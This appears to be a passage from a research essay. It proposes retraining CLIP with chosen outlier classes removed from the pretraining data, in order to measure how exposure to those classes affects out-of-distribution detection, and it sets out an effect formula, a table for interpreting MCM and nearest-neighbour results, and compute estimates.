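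They also deleted the ID classes along with the outliers. If exposure to the ID classes helps detection and exposure to the outliers hurts it, the two effects could cancel. The results show that deleting familiar classes does not necessarily ruin detection, and the direction of the effect can depend on the detection score. The results are weak evidence about CLIP because this network learned from class labels and three-dimensional shapes.

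*Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) describes a related experiment on photographs, which trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet both in full and with only the unseen classes removed. The paper measures how accurately a method sorts images into seen and newly discovered categories, which is a different task from rejecting outliers.

### The missing experiment

A direct test on CLIP would combine the 2023 retraining method with outlier classes. It could use ImageNet-1K as the ID set.

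1. Choose outlier classes from ImageNet-21K. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) provides a recipe: drop every ImageNet-1K class, along with broader and narrower terms for it, and keep classes with at least 200 images. This leaves 12,563 candidates.
2. Pick some near outliers and some far ones, and divide them at random into two groups, A and B.
3. Find the pretraining pairs that belong to each group. A caption search should cover synonyms, scientific names and other languages. An image search should find pictures whose captions don't name the animal or object.
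4. Train one CLIP model without group A, one without group B, and one without an equal number of random pairs. Repeat each run with different random seeds.
5. Measure the AUROC of MCM and of nearest neighbours on both groups, using the same ID test images throughout.

With two groups, each class is absent from one model's training data and present in another's. Differences in difficulty between classes therefore largely cancel out, unlike in a comparison of NINCO's nine unfamiliar classes with its 55 familiar ones.

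To be thorough, the deletion should remove every image-caption pair in which either the image or the caption shows the concept. But an image search for tayras may also catch weasels, which are an ID class. Losing those pictures could lower the scores of ID images and make detection worse for reasons unrelated to the model's exposure to tayras. The researchers would therefore need to check accuracy on the ID classes after the deletion. They should also test whether each model can still identify the deleted classes. If it does so easily, the search has probably missed many pictures, although a descriptive name such as "black-footed cat" could allow a correct guess.

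Let $A$ be the AUROC for one group of outliers. The effect of deleting that group is

$$E = \bigl(A^{\text{del}}_{\text{removed}} - A^{\text{rand}}_{\text{removed}}\bigr) - \bigl(A^{\text{del}}_{\text{kept}} - A^{\text{rand}}_{\text{kept}}\bigr),$$

where "del" is the model trained without the group and "rand" is the model trained without random pairs. Suppose AUROC on the removed classes is 74% for the random control and 70% after the deletion, while on the kept classes it is 75% and 74%. The effect is then $-4-(-1) = -3$ points. The one point lost on the kept classes reflects general damage to the model, so it does not count as an effect of exposure.

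The two scores together would show where exposure acts.

| Effect on MCM | Effect on nearest neighbours | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls | AUROC falls | Exposure helps the image encoder separate these outliers from the ID classes. |
| AUROC falls | no change | Exposure mainly weakens the match between outliers and ID names. |
| no change | AUROC falls | Exposure improves the image features, but MCM does not benefit. |
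| no change | no change | CLIP rejects these outliers equally well without having met them. |
| AUROC rises | AUROC rises | Exposure makes these outliers harder to reject. |

The second row could occur because CLIP's training pushes a photograph captioned "tayra" away from every other caption in its batch, including any that mention weasels. MCM would benefit from this directly, while a score that ignores text might not. The last row could occur if many web captions call a fur seal a "sea lion", since training would then pull the outlier towards an ID name. MCM's AUROC might also rise while that of nearest neighbours fell, which would mean the captions make MCM worse at detecting outliers whose images the encoder has learned to tell apart.

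Training another model could separate the effect of seeing images from the effect of seeing names. Its training data would keep the pictures of tayras but replace "tayra" in their captions with a general word such as "animal". If detection got worse only when the pictures were removed, losing the name would not explain the drop.

Finding no effect would be informative only if the estimate were precise and the deletion thorough. Even then, CLIP might be relying on images of close relatives of the deleted animals. The researchers could test this by deleting increasingly broad groups, first tayras and then other relatives of the weasel that are not ID classes. Comparing the results would show how similar training images must be to the outlier to help CLIP detect it, much as the 2023 and 2024 experiments did for style.

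The size of the effect would indicate how much of CLIP's lead comes from exposure. On OpenOOD's far outliers, CLIP with MCM leads a ResNet-50 with MSP by about five AUROC points. If the retrained model had a similar lead and deletion reduced it by two points, exposure to those classes would account for about 40% of the lead. On near outliers, the base CLIP model trails the ResNet-50, but the experiment could still show whether exposure narrows or widens the gap.

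A university laboratory could run this experiment. Each of the 2023 models took several days to train on one machine with eight GPUs, and training on three versions of the data with three seeds each would require nine such runs. The baseline trained on LAION-200M alone reached 62.1% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 63.4% of OpenAI's model with the same architecture, so the results would be relevant to CLIP models that people use.
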